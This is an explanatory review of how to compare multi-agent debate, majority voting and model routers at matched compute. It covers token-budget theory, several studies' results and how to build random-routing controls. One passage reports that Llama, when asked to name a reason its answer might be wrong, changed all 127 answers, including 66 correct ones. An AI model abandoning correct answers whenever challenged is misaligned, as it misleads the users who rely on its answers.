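Two papers from 2024 argued for budget-aware evaluation, using models that are now long out of date. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) proposed reporting accuracy against the number of calls, total tokens and monetary cost. They preferred tokens as the most complete measure, partly because many providers then charged the same price for input and output. Nguyen and colleagues note that input is now often cheaper, which favors methods that use a lot of input. Wang and colleagues also pointed out that when one request returns several samples, the buyer pays for the input only once.

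One study tested seven methods on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, among other models, with about 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Sample-and-vote drew 20 samples, a debate of six agents over three rounds made 18 calls, and Reflexion, in which a model reflects on failed attempts, made up to 19. The first six calls of the debate were identical to sample-and-vote because the agents had not yet read each other's answers. After that, the debate gained less from each call. Sample-and-vote matched or beat both debate and Reflexion on all five datasets.

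Game of 24, the arithmetic puzzle from Stechly and colleagues' tests, was an exception. *Tree of Thoughts*, a method that explores several partial solutions and asks a model which to abandon, beat sample-and-vote at equal budgets with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5. Accuracy fell steeply when Wang and colleagues abandoned partial solutions at random, so the model's evaluations helped. They were also expensive. With GPT-4 as evaluator, 100 puzzles cost about $160 and accuracy was 76%. Using GPT-3.5 as evaluator cut the cost to about $34 and lowered accuracy only to 72%.

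Kapoor and colleagues made a similar point about coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each problem in their version came with example tests, so a program could tell the system when to try again. They built three simple baselines:

- *Retry* called the same model up to five times until its code passed the tests.
- *Warming* did the same but made the output a little more random each time.
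- *Escalation* started with a cheap model and moved to more expensive ones after each failure.

The best of three published agents was not significantly more accurate than warming. Two of the agents cost over 50% more than warming, and the third cost over 50 times as much. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no earlier paper that had compared a new agent with these baselines on HumanEval. They thought planning and reflection might still help on harder programming tasks.

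Later researchers accounted for compute in their comparisons but did not settle on one budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* matched reasoning tokens and found that a single agent performed better. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, compared 34 configurations at up to 20 times the compute of a single reasoning pass and found that several agents performed better, especially on harder tasks. Sample-and-vote stopped improving earlier in their tests.

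### When is reading worth the tokens?

Nguyen and colleagues offer a theory that helps explain some of this disagreement. They assume that each agent has a fixed window of W tokens, which has to cover both reading and reasoning. The question takes q tokens, each message from another agent takes m, and fixed overhead takes c. In a group of n agents, the room left for an agent's own reasoning is:

g = W − q − c − (n − 1)m

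In one of their settings, W is 2,000 tokens, the question averages 128, each message takes 320 and overhead takes 64. An agent that reads no messages has 1,808 tokens left for reasoning. An agent in a debate of five has 528, and an agent in a debate of six has 208.

The theory then needs to know how accurate an agent is with g tokens of reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues measured this by cutting single agents off at different lengths, and they fitted a curve to the results:

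accuracy = p × φ(g), where φ(g) = g^k / (g^k + h^k)

Here p is the agent's accuracy with no token limit, φ(g) is the fraction of p it reaches with g tokens, h is the number of tokens at which that fraction is one half, and k sets how steeply accuracy rises. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, p was 87.4%, h was 256 tokens and k was 6.9. The curve gives an accuracy of about 87% with 528 tokens and about 17% with 208. Adding a sixth agent to the debate would leave most agents unable to finish their reasoning.

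Adding agents also adds votes, which the theory accounts for with the effective vote count from the previous section. The square root of that count is multiplied by the correct answer's lead over the most common wrong answer. Each new agent raises the effective vote count but reduces the lead, so under a tight window the best group size is intermediate. Once the correct answer no longer leads, further votes make the group worse.

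Sample-and-vote spends no tokens on such reading. Each voter has W − q − c tokens for reasoning, which is at least as many as a debating agent has. If more room never lowers accuracy and reading adds nothing, then each voter is at least as accurate as each debating agent. With the same number of votes and the same overlap in errors, the sample-and-vote result must also be at least as accurate as the debate result, which means that sample-and-vote *weakly dominates* debate. The proof covers a vote taken before the agents revise their answers, so it doesn't account for any benefit from revision.

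Reading can still pay if it raises the accuracy that an agent could reach with unlimited room. Call that rise Δp. Debate can win only if:

Δp × φ(g in debate) > p × (φ(g in voting) − φ(g in debate))

The left side is the gain from reading, reduced because the agent has limited room to use it. The right side is the accuracy lost because reading uses up reasoning tokens. In the example, a Δp of about 0.6 percentage points would be enough with five agents, but with six it would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible.

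To estimate Δp, Nguyen and colleagues compared agents with and without access to another agent's answer, giving both the same room for reasoning. With the other answer, Falcon3-7B gained 2.3 and 4.1 points on two tasks, while Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.0 and 3.8. Reading another agent's answer may therefore help some models when there is plenty of room, but these tests found no reliable benefit. Sample-and-vote did at least as well as debate in 93% of 980 combinations of model, task, window and group size. Its advantage was large in small windows and almost disappeared in large ones, as the theory predicts.

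The models had at most 12 billion parameters and usually needed only a few hundred tokens to solve a problem. Models that reason for thousands of tokens would run out of tokens at much larger windows, so the group sizes won't apply to them. The theory also assumes that reading and reasoning share one token allowance. If every agent can read its messages without giving up reasoning tokens, m is effectively zero and the trade-off disappears. Nguyen and colleagues note that Wunderlich and colleagues gave each agent its own context in this way and got the opposite ranking.

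## What happened when multi-agent debate met a baseline with the same budget?

In 2023, Du and colleagues introduced debates of the kind described in the previous section and reported clear gains on reasoning tasks. But their three-agent debate produced nine answers, while the vote they compared it with used only three.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment that year and let sample-and-vote use as many answers as the debate did. They used all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, whereas the original experiment used 100. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

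| Answers generated | Debate | Sample-and-vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate looks slightly better than a vote over three answers, but it scores 5.2 points worse than a vote over nine, a gap of nearly four standard errors. The 2.1-point gap at six answers is less certain. The model was an early version of GPT-3.5, so the scores are out of date, but later researchers have repeatedly found much the same pattern.

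### Why reading other answers may not help on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers a theoretical explanation. In its model, each agent holds a belief about which answer is correct and updates it by Bayes' rule after seeing the other agents' answers. Under the model's assumptions, an agent's belief in the correct answer is a *martingale*, meaning that a round of debate may raise or lower it, but its expected value after the round equals its value before.

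Suppose an agent's belief is a bag of ten balls, seven of them marked with the right answer. The agent reads two other agents' answers and adds a ball marked with each. If those agents are also right 70% of the time, the bag gains 1.4 right balls on average, so the expected share of right balls is (7 + 1.4) / 12, which is still 70%. Voting helps because it pools several answers, but the agents could have voted without reading each other's answers first. *Debate or Vote* therefore concludes that voting accounts for most of the gain.

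Debate can do better if right answers tend to come with more convincing arguments. If the agent added two balls for every right answer it read and one for every wrong answer, the expected share would rise to about 73%. The dispute is therefore over whether models find correct arguments more persuasive than incorrect ones. That depends on how actual models behave, so a theorem can't settle it. *Debate or Vote* reports experiments that support the martingale pattern and also analyzes cases in which beliefs drift during a debate.

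### Twenty-three models against nine samples

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested debate on 23 openly available models with between 0.6 billion and 109 billion parameters. Three agents debated for three rounds. The control took nine separate answers from the same model and voted. Each model answered 100 questions from each of four tests: arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU (academic multiple-choice questions) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). These are the average scores:

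| Test | One agent | Debate | Nine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate scored 3.3 points higher than a single agent on GSM8K, 6.6 higher on MMLU and 5.7 higher on CommonsenseQA. The single agent was apparently told to double-check its answer, so it may not be a strict single-pass baseline. Debate had no advantage over a vote among nine answers. The vote was 2.3 points ahead on CommonsenseQA, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.011), and the differences on the other three tests were indistinguishable from zero.

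Debate and the control made the same number of calls, and debate generated only 1.06 times as many tokens. But debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long. It therefore failed to beat a control that used less compute, and matching the two on tokens or time instead of calls would not make the comparison more favorable to debate.

On a fifth task, writing short biographies of computer scientists, 55.6% of the checkable claims were correct after debate, compared with 64.6% in the nine-sample control. This evidence is weaker because the scoring pooled claims from nine biographies in the control but only three in the debate.

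Ferreira and colleagues chose models that are small by current standards because neither debate nor voting can improve much on a model that already answers nearly everything correctly. The results may not carry over to leading models on tasks that are still hard for them.

### How a debate can correct errors and still not win

In the transcripts, the agents did correct one another. They changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. Individual agents therefore became more accurate, whereas under a strict martingale their expected accuracy would have stayed the same.

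Many such corrections have no effect on the final vote. Suppose three agents are each right 70% of the time with independent errors, as in the earlier voting example, and any agent in the minority joins the majority after reading the others' answers. Exactly two agents are right 44.1% of the time, and the third then corrects its answer. Exactly one is right 18.9% of the time, and it then abandons the right answer. Helpful changes outnumber harmful ones by more than two to one, and each agent's accuracy rises from 70% to 78.4%, but a vote before the debate would also have scored 78.4%.

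Real debates did more than this. Teams using one model overturned 42.9% of wrong first-round majorities, and teams using different models overturned 63.7%. In ten mixed teams, average accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the agents first read one another's answers, then hardly changed through five rounds. But that first exchange takes three more calls, and three more independent answers can also outvote a wrong majority. The comparison with nine votes suggests that extra independent answers work at least as well as debate.

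Ferreira and colleagues tested debate in 80 teams of three different models, where exchange might be more useful because the models know different things. The control was a vote over nine answers from the same three models, in the same proportions. If all nine answers had come from one model, a win for debate might only have shown that a mixed team is better. Debate scored 88.4% on average and the mixed vote 89.4%. The gap was again about one point with a second set of questions.

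Giving the agents different characters, such as a Baroque music theorist or a Zen master who speaks in riddles, made the results worse. Even debate among three nearly identical characters scored 4.3 points lower on GSM8K and 7.3 points lower on CommonsenseQA than ordinary debate, so the problem was giving the agents characters at all, rather than making those characters different.

Debate did beat the matched vote with one kind of mixed team. Teams of five agents drawn from four models, with the weakest model used twice, scored 2.8 points higher than the vote on MMLU. This was one of 20 comparisons between mixed teams and their controls, and the same teams were 1.25 points behind on GSM8K, so the MMLU result would need repeating.

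### Revising alone and revising together

An agent that revises its answer after a debate has had both a second attempt and new material to read. Bertalanič and Fortuna separated the effects of these using the controls described in the previous section, with teams of ten agents over three rounds. They also tested a single agent with ten times the usual output limit and instructions to work carefully and verify. GSM-Hard is a version of GSM8K with awkwardly large numbers, and MMLU-Hard is a selection of difficult MMLU subjects.

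| Test and model | One short answer | Debate | Revising alone | Unrelated reasoning | One longer pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 18.7% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 40.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
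| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 46.7% |

Agents that revised alone beat the debate in all six rows, with the same number of calls and less than half the tokens. The Llama gaps are within the noise, though, and the published p-value of 0.002 for Ministral on MMLU-Hard looks too low. Ministral's gap there is ten answers out of 300, and the test that Bertalanič and Fortuna used can't give a p-value below about 0.004 for a gap of that size, even if every disagreement favored revising alone. The GSM-Hard evidence is much firmer, since Qwen answered 1,017 problems three times each and Ministral's gap was nearly 28 points.

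The two models responded differently to debate. On GSM-Hard, a Ministral agent that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the other agents' responses. In 100 cases, the Ministral team was right when its agents revised alone but wrong when they debated. Most of the agents had started with the right answer in 56 of those cases. Qwen's agents mostly converged. On MMLU-Hard, 90.1% of them ended with the same answer after debating, compared with 81.7% after revising alone, but debate was less accurate. In a preliminary test on GSM-Hard with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, agreement reached 96.5%, and debate again scored lower than revising alone (58.6% versus 63.0%).

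Huang and colleagues' models usually became less accurate when they reviewed their own reasoning, but revising alone produced large gains for Bertalanič and Fortuna's agents. Part of that gain may have come from extra room to work on the second attempt, because the first prompt asked for at most four lines. Bertalanič and Fortuna did not test a vote over thirty separate answers, which would have shown whether revision was a good use of the calls.

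The single longer pass beat the debate in four of the six rows. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen scored 66.7% with 619 tokens, while the debate scored 60.7% with 17,401. The longer pass also had different instructions, so length was not the only change, and the models stopped long before they reached the limit, so this was not a test of ten times the compute. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe the longer pass as comparable to debate or better for all the models, which is too strong because Qwen's debate scored 15 points higher on GSM-Hard.

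### When a technical limit decides the result

Debate transcripts can fill a model's *context window*, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once, even when single answers never do. In the first runs by Ferreira and colleagues, this happened in some debates, and the agents returned empty final answers, which the scoring program counted as wrong. The problem affected only five of the 23 models, but it put debate 1.84 points behind the vote on average. With a larger window, the gap shrank to 0.06 points.

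The 350-token output limit that Bertalanič and Fortuna first tried had a similar effect. It left 82.2% of Ministral's final-round answers in MMLU-Hard debates unreadable, compared with 30.3% when the agents revised alone, and debate scored 26.3 points lower as a result. Raising the limit reduced the gap to the 3.3 points in the table.

Token limits can also make debate look better than it is. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, debate initially led the nine-sample vote by 3.2 points across the 23 models, though not by a statistically significant margin. Ferreira and colleagues then found that their software had given eight reasoning models only 4,096 tokens for thinking instead of 40,960. The separate samples often ran out of tokens partway through a solution, while later debate rounds could start from another agent's answer and finish sooner. With the full allowance,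 debate scored 54.3% and the vote 54.9%, both well above the single agent's 49.1%.

Debate did better than the vote on one measure, generating a median of 0.6 times as many tokens for about the same score. But it also processed far more input, with prompts of 100,000 tokens or more in the third round for some models, so which system is cheaper depends on the relative price of input and output tokens.

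### Can a cheap signal tell when to debate?

Even if debate is no better on average, it might be worth using on selected questions. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) looked for a way to select them in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*. They compared a single answer, a vote of three, and a seven-call debate between two agents with a moderator. Each method could generate at most 960 tokens per question. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, and their main test was 300 MuSiQue questions, which require combining facts from several passages.

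Debate was the best of the three methods only for Llama on MuSiQue, where it scored 43.7% and the vote scored 40.3%. Debate was right and the vote wrong on 47 questions, while the reverse was true on 37, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Although the methods had the same token limit, the median debate generated 518 tokens and the median vote 26, so any real advantage could have come from the longer outputs.

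The signal was disagreement among the three votes, which is available before any debate begins. Llama's results on MuSiQue were as follows:

| The three votes | Questions | Vote was right | Debate corrected it | Debate spoiled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 66 | 17 | 18 |
| Two the same | 99 | 43 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 12 | 16 | 2 |

Debate helped most when all three votes differed. Hu and colleagues describe these questions as safe for debate, because debate rarely spoiled a correct answer. That is largely because there were few correct answers to spoil, since the vote was right on only 12 of the 74 questions. Ministral's vote was right on about 18 of the 93 questions where all three differed, and debate spoiled nine of those correct answers.

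The signal also misses most of the questions on which debate helps. Of the 47 corrections, 31 came when at least two votes agreed. In 17 of those 31, the votes were unanimous and wrong, so there was no disagreement to detect. Across all questions where at least two votes agreed, debate did slightly more harm than good.

A rule that used debate only when all three votes differed scored 45.0% with Llama and 50.7% with Ministral. The best single method scored 43.7% and 49.0%, and neither gain was statistically significant. An oracle router, which picks between the vote and the debate after seeing the correct answer, would have scored 56.0% and 58.0%.

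Hu and colleagues also told Llama, on the 127 unanimous questions, to give one reason its answer might be wrong and then decide whether to change the answer. It changed all 127 answers, including the 66 that were right. Perhaps the model changes its answer whenever it is challenged, or the wording of the request pushed it toward a change. Either way, the response could not help them decide when to debate.

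### Where exchange has a better chance

In *MADIAVE*, Huang and Caragea (2025) report more favorable results on a different kind of task. Their agents look at a product's photo and title and infer an attribute that the title doesn't state, such as the neckline of a dress. Each agent explains whether it based its choice on the image, the text or both, and the others can then reconsider. Every model in their main comparison scored higher with debate than alone. Most of the improvement came in the first round or two, and further rounds brought no gain.

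Huang and Caragea include a majority vote as a control because a single model is an easy comparison. Two agents debating for five rounds make ten calls, so a matched vote would need ten answers. The token counts would still differ, though perhaps by less than in a text debate, because both systems process the photo on every call. The test has 1,610 items, so a one-point lead is about 16 answers. If debate and voting disagreed on 150 items, chance alone would typically shift the difference by about 12 answers, so a one-point lead over the vote would be encouraging but not convincing.

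Exchange between agents could still plausibly help with product photos, because one agent may notice a detail that another missed, and the second can check it by looking again. This makes right answers more persuasive than wrong ones, which debate requires to work. The same could be true of other tasks where a solution is hard to find but easy to confirm, although a reliable checker, if one exists, could also pick the right answer from separate samples.

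Exchanging messages has a clearer advantage when the agents hold different information. If one agent knows a company's revenue and another knows its costs, neither can reliably work out the profit alone, however many times it answers. Ferreira and colleagues note that earlier research on using debate to supervise AI systems found the clearest benefits where participants had unequal information. Even then, agents have to use what they read, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's five agents with split evidence scored worse than guessing. If the evidence doesn't have to be split, the fair baseline is one agent that has all of it.

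That baseline did better in the previous section's comparison at equal reasoning tokens, while Wunderlich and colleagues' agents with separate contexts outperformed a single agent. Together, these results suggest that exchange between agents is most promising on hard problems where one agent uses a long prompt poorly or more sampling has stopped helping, and where each agent has enough room to read the others' output and still reason.

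## How is a random-routing control built, and what does it measure?

When Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi used debate only on questions where three votes all differed, Llama scored 45.0%, against 40.3% for the vote alone. To check whether the rule for choosing questions deserves credit for the gain, we can compare it with random allocation, which uses the same number of debates on questions picked by chance. A short formula gives the expected score for random allocation.

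### The router's lead is a covariance

For each item, let R be 1 if the router escalates it to the higher-compute route and 0 otherwise. Let D be the benefit of escalation, the item's score on the higher-compute route minus its score on the lower-compute route. If answers are scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong, D is +1 when escalation corrects a wrong answer, −1 when it makes a right answer wrong, and 0 when it doesn't change the score.

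An item adds D to the system's gain only if the router escalates it. The average gain over never escalating is therefore E[RD], where E means the average over all items. The random control escalates the same share of items, E[R], without regard to D, so its expected gain is E[R] × E[D]. Subtracting one from the other gives:

router's lead over random = E[RD] − E[R] × E[D] = Cov(R, D)

The last term is the covariance of R and D, a standard measure of whether two quantities tend to be high together. If r is the escalation rate, we can also write it as:

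Cov(R, D) = r(1 − r) × (average D of escalated items − average D of the others)

The lead is zero if escalation helps the escalated items only as much as it would help the rest, however much it helps on average. A low escalation rate r also limits the lead, because the lead scales with r(1 − r), which is 0.25 when the router escalates half the items but only 0.09 when it escalates a tenth.

Suppose the cheap route gets 70 of 100 items right. The expensive route would rescue 15 wrong answers and spoil 5 right ones, so D averages +0.10. Escalating 20 items at random gains two right answers on average. Here are three routers that also escalate 20 items each:

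| The router escalates | Rescued | Spoiled | Score | Lead over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly items that benefit | 9 | 1 | 78 | +6 |
| A typical mix of items | 3 | 1 | 72 | 0 |
| Mostly items that neither route can solve | 0 | 0 | 70 | −2 |

The second router's system scores two points higher than the cheap route, but a router that picked items at random would have done as well. The whole gain therefore comes from the expensive route, and none from the router's choices.

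The same calculation works for the debate rule. Debating all 300 questions would have corrected 47 of the vote's answers and spoiled 37, a net gain of 10. The rule selected 74 questions for debate, and debating 74 random ones would have gained about 2.5 on average. The rule gained 14, about 11.5 questions (3.8 percentage points) more than random allocation. The gain from random choices would typically vary by about four questions, so this difference is unlikely to be luck. The rule looked weaker in the previous section because it was compared there with debating every question.

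The third router in the table sends the hardest items to the more expensive route, but those are not necessarily the items that benefit most from it. D is zero for an item that is too hard for both routes, as it is for an item that is easy for both.

A related problem appears in LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark*, a vendor's test of its own routers, which choose among three Gemini models at different prices. One router uses hand-written rules to score a prompt's complexity. On the training prompts, this score barely predicted when the cheapest model's response would be worse than the flagship's. Its AUC was 0.524, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The rules picked up features such as code, which indicate the type of prompt but little about whether a cheap model can handle it.

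With more than two routes, the router's lead over random routing is a sum of covariances. Each route contributes the covariance between whether an item takes that route (1 or 0) and the score the item would get on it.

### Shuffling the routes

To build the control, experimenters can proceed as follows:

1. Run the router on the test items and record the route it picks for each.
2. Shuffle the list of routes and deal it back out to the items.
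3. Score the result, leaving everything else unchanged and still counting the cost of the router.
4. Repeat with many random seeds, and report the average score and the spread.
5. Repeat the whole exercise, shuffling only within each dataset.

Shuffling keeps the number of items on each route exactly the same, whereas drawing a route separately for each item preserves it only on average, which adds unnecessary noise.

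The control needs many seeds because a single shuffle can score unusually well by chance. In the example with 100 items, random escalation gains two right answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. A router that gained four would double that average, but about one shuffle in five would match or beat it. This share is worth reporting because it shows how easily chance could produce the router's score.

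If the experimenters have already run every route on every item, they can score each shuffle from the recorded results without making new model calls. They can also calculate the expected score directly from the formula. The spread across shuffles reflects only the randomness of the assignment. The experimenters need to resample the items to estimate how the lead might change with different test items, and rerun the models to see how it might change if the models answered again.

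LiteLLM recorded one response from each of its three models to each of 300 prompts. A judge from a different provider compared the chosen responses with the flagship's, counting ties as half a win, so always using the flagship scores 50%. The rule-based router scored 41.5%. Randomly shuffling the router's choices across prompts, so that each model still handled the same number, scored 39.2%. The 95% interval for the router's lead ran from −0.2 to 4.8 points. The shuffle used only one fixed seed, although a thousand shuffles would have taken little extra compute because every response was already recorded.

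LiteLLM also tested a semantic router, which compares the meaning of a prompt with labeled examples. At about the same cost, it scored 46.8%, 7.7 points more than the shuffle. But the shuffle still sent each model as many prompts as the rule-based router had, and most of those went to the middle model, which cost 14 times as much as the cheapest one and scored lower. Much of the semantic router's lead could therefore come from using a better mix of models, not from matching models to prompts.

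We can estimate how much. The semantic router sent 38% of prompts to the flagship. If it sent the rest to the cheapest model, which scored 43.7% when used for everything, then a random mix in those proportions would score:

0.38 × 50% + 0.62 × 43.7% = 46.1%

The lead would shrink from 7.7 points to 0.7. The control needs to match the counts because matching the cost is not enough, and each router needs its own shuffle.

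### Choosing the item or recognizing the dataset

A test often combines several datasets, and a router can do well just by telling them apart. Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions from an easy dataset and a hard one. Escalating a question to the expensive route never changes the result on the easy set, but escalating every hard question adds 20 points on the hard set. A router that escalates all the hard questions and no easy ones raises the overall score by 10 points. Shuffling its routes across the whole test sends half of each dataset to the expensive route on average and gains 5 points, so the router leads by 5. Shuffling within each dataset changes nothing, because all the questions in a dataset already have the same route, so the router's lead is zero.

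In general, the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(R, D) = average covariance within datasets + covariance between the datasets' averages

The router's lead over the shuffle within datasets measures what it gains by telling inputs apart within each dataset, with each dataset weighted by its size. Its lead over the shuffle across datasets also includes what it gains by recognizing the dataset, so the difference between the two leads measures that second gain.

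Recognizing the dataset can be useful in practice. If a company's users send both greetings and tax questions, a router that separates them saves money. But a simple rule for each type of request could do the same, and the benefit depends on the mix of requests. A benchmark that mixes grade-school arithmetic with research-level questions makes them unusually easy to separate.

### ODAR

*ODAR* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that sends each question down one of three paths. A simple formula uses 24 features of the question to estimate its difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1. Below 0.3, GPT-5.1 answers alone. Between 0.3 and 0.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks GPT-5.1's answer. At 0.7 or above, GPT-5.1 gives one answer and Claude gives five, and a scoring rule based on the models' confidence picks one of the six. The paths take one, two and six calls and receive 41%, 35% and 24%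 of questions, an average of 2.55 calls per question.

The random-routing control assigns questions to the paths by chance in those proportions and leaves everything else alone. The scores are averages over 23 benchmarks:

| System | Average score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 77.6% | – |
| Random routing | 81.3% | 3.7 points |
| Full system | 89.6% | 8.3 points |

The first 3.7 points come from the extra calls, the second model and the scoring rule, and require no skill in deciding where to use them. The other 8.3 points are the router's lead over random routing.

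However, the 8.3 points may partly reflect recognition of the benchmark each question comes from. Ma and colleagues shuffled across the entire collection, and the share of questions on the six-call path ranges from 4% for instruction following to 53% for a group of especially hard tests. The most influential of the 24 features is the estimated probability that a question is about mathematics. Others record whether the question has an image or is multiple choice, which also helps to identify the benchmark.

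This could matter a lot on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The gains there are the same, 3.7 points for random routing and a further 8.3 for the full system. But the router sends 93% of these questions down the six-call path, while the random control sends about 24%, so the full system makes many more calls on this benchmark.

Shuffling routes within the benchmark would keep the share of questions sent down the six-call path at 93%. If only that path helps, its average benefit must be 3.7 / 0.24, or about 15 points, so sending a random 93% of questions down it would gain about 14 points, more than the full system's gain of 12. If the two-call path helps just as much, the same calculation gives a gain of about 6 points. The router's skill at choosing among these questions could therefore add about 6 points or nothing at all, and finding out which would require the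 within-benchmark shuffle.

A smaller problem is that Ma and colleagues matched the proportions over all questions but averaged the scores over benchmarks, so a benchmark with 100 questions counts as much as one with 12,032. If we weight their eight categories equally, the full system's share on the six-call path is 29%, compared with the control's 24%. The two systems made the same number of calls in total, but their average number of calls probably differs when benchmarks are weighted equally, as they are in the table's average.

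There are also reasons to doubt *ODAR*'s numbers. Ma and colleagues say they used a version of GPT-5.1 released in January 2025, months before GPT-5 came out. They report an average cost of 2.55 times that of a single call, but 2.55 is the average number of calls. Their costs for the three paths are 1.0, 4.2 and 16.0, which give an average of about 5.7. The single model scores 77.6% in this comparison but 79.8% in their main results, and against the higher baseline random routing would gain only 1.5 points. *ODAR* is more useful as an example of the design than as evidence of how much routing helps.

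### A much smaller lead on biology questions

*Routing Beyond Task Categories* (Tariq and Guinan, 2026) reports a router that did almost no better than chance on multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a test of skills for biology research. In one system, the cheap model Haiku 5.5 answers every question, and a learned policy reads the question and the answer and decides whether to call another model as well. The policy estimates D itself, which is how much the second model would improve the probability of a correct answer. *ODAR*'s router instead learned to predict a mix of how long people take to solve a question and whether GPT-5.1 gets it wrong.

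Haiku alone answered 85 of 144 new questions correctly. The learned policy sent four questions to GPT-5.6 Luna, all ones where Haiku had declined to choose an answer. Luna answered two of them correctly, raising the total to 87.

The random rule in this study also starts with Haiku and calls Luna with a fixed probability whenever Haiku declines. Haiku declined 16 times, and Luna was right on seven of those questions. A probability of 16.3% makes the rule's expected cost equal to the learned policy's, and the rule's expected score is then 85 + 0.163 × 7 = 86.14. The learned policy leads by 0.86 of one answer.

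Even this small lead depends on how we match the two systems. At equal cost, the random rule makes only 2.6 extra calls on average, because the learned policy happened to choose questions that were cheap to escalate. If both make four extra calls, random choices among the 16 questions would rescue 1.75 on average, compared with the policy's two, and would rescue two or more about 61% of the time.

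This control is stricter than the one in *ODAR* because it keeps one of the router's best signals, the fact that Haiku declined to answer. A less informed control sends a random 5% of questions to Luna and the rest to Haiku. Its expected score is 85.05 at nearly the same cost, so the learned policy leads it by almost two answers. More than half of that lead disappears when the random rule takes into account whether Haiku answered. Like shuffling within a dataset, randomizing only among these 16 questions measures what the router adds to information that anyone could use.

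Four escalations are too few to show whether the policy has any skill. Tariq and Guinan also added the comparison after seeing the results and calculated the 16.3% from the same 144 questions. When they chose the probability from older questions, the learned policy led by 0.95 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.45 to 2.95. They conclude that the value of the policy's more elaborate features remains unresolved.

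Tariq and Guinan ran another shuffle that is easy to confuse with random routing. They retrained a second router, which reads only the question, after scrambling the records of which model had been right. The scrambled version changed the model on 16 questions, correcting one answer and making another wrong, while the properly trained version changed it on four. Scrambling the training data tests whether the router learned a real pattern, but it does not keep the route counts, so it can't replace a shuffle of the routes.

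### Random content

When a control randomly picks the text a model reads, that text should be about as long as the text it replaces, because extra tokens alone can change a score. It should also have the same format, the same place in the prompt and, if it is a list, the same number of entries. The easiest way to meet these conditions is to swap real content between items, preferably items with content of similar length.

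The experimenters also have to decide whether the random draw may match the router's choice. With the rubric judge's four rubrics, a random draw agrees with the router on 30% of comparisons. Suppose the judge scores 80% with the router's choice and 70% with any other rubric. If the experimenters allow matches, the random control scores 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 70% = 73%, and the router leads by 7 points. If they exclude matches, the control scores 70%, and the router leads by 10 points.

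Both methods are legitimate. The first measures the router against chance, as the covariance formula does, while the second compares right rubrics with wrong ones. The difference is large when there are only a few routes, so experimenters should say which they used. It is also impossible to exclude every match and keep the proportions if one rubric covers more than half the items. If the router picks the accuracy rubric for 60% of comparisons, only 40% of the rubrics are different, so at least 20% of comparisons must keep the accuracy rubric.

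*Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used random content to test an assistant that watches a person's computer activity and offers help. A small model decides when the assistant should step in. It also lists up to 20 items that seem relevant, such as files, applications and searches, and gives each a relevance score. A language model then reads the list and the recent activity and writes a suggestion.

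The control replaces the real list with one of the same length, drawn at random from the names in the training data. The timing, the activity history and the instructions stay the same. Liu and colleagues tested 14 language models and scored the suggestions by F1, which combines how often the suggestions were acceptable with how few opportunities the assistant missed. The average F1 was 74.0 with the real lists and 65.4 with the random ones. All 14 models did worse with random lists, by 1.1 to 20.7 points.

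Besides their content, the random and real lists differed in their relevance scores. Every random entry had a score of 0.5, whereas the real lists had varying scores, with the highest first. In one example from the instructions, the top entry is a Python file with a score of 0.78. A model might rely more on an entry marked 0.78 than on one marked 0.5, and identical scores give it no basis for preferring any entry. The constant score could therefore have lowered the results by hiding which entry mattered, or raised them by making the model less likely to act on irrelevant names.

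Keeping the original scores and replacing only the names would remove this difference. Another run with the real names and a constant score of 0.5 would show how much the scores matter on their own. Drawing names from the whole training vocabulary also changes the kind of entry, for example by putting a website where the real list had a file. Swapping complete lists between moments of activity would give a more realistic mixture.

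Liu and colleagues also kept the same random lists across the three runs they averaged. The spread between those runs therefore reflects variation in the models' output and its scoring, but not variation in which names were drawn.

Another control in this experiment lets the assistant step in at every opportunity, which lowered F1 by 3.2 points on average. This control changes both the number of interventions and their timing. Testing the timing alone would require the assistant to step in equally often but at random moments, and this experiment has no such random allocation.

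### Why a wrong route can exaggerate the gain

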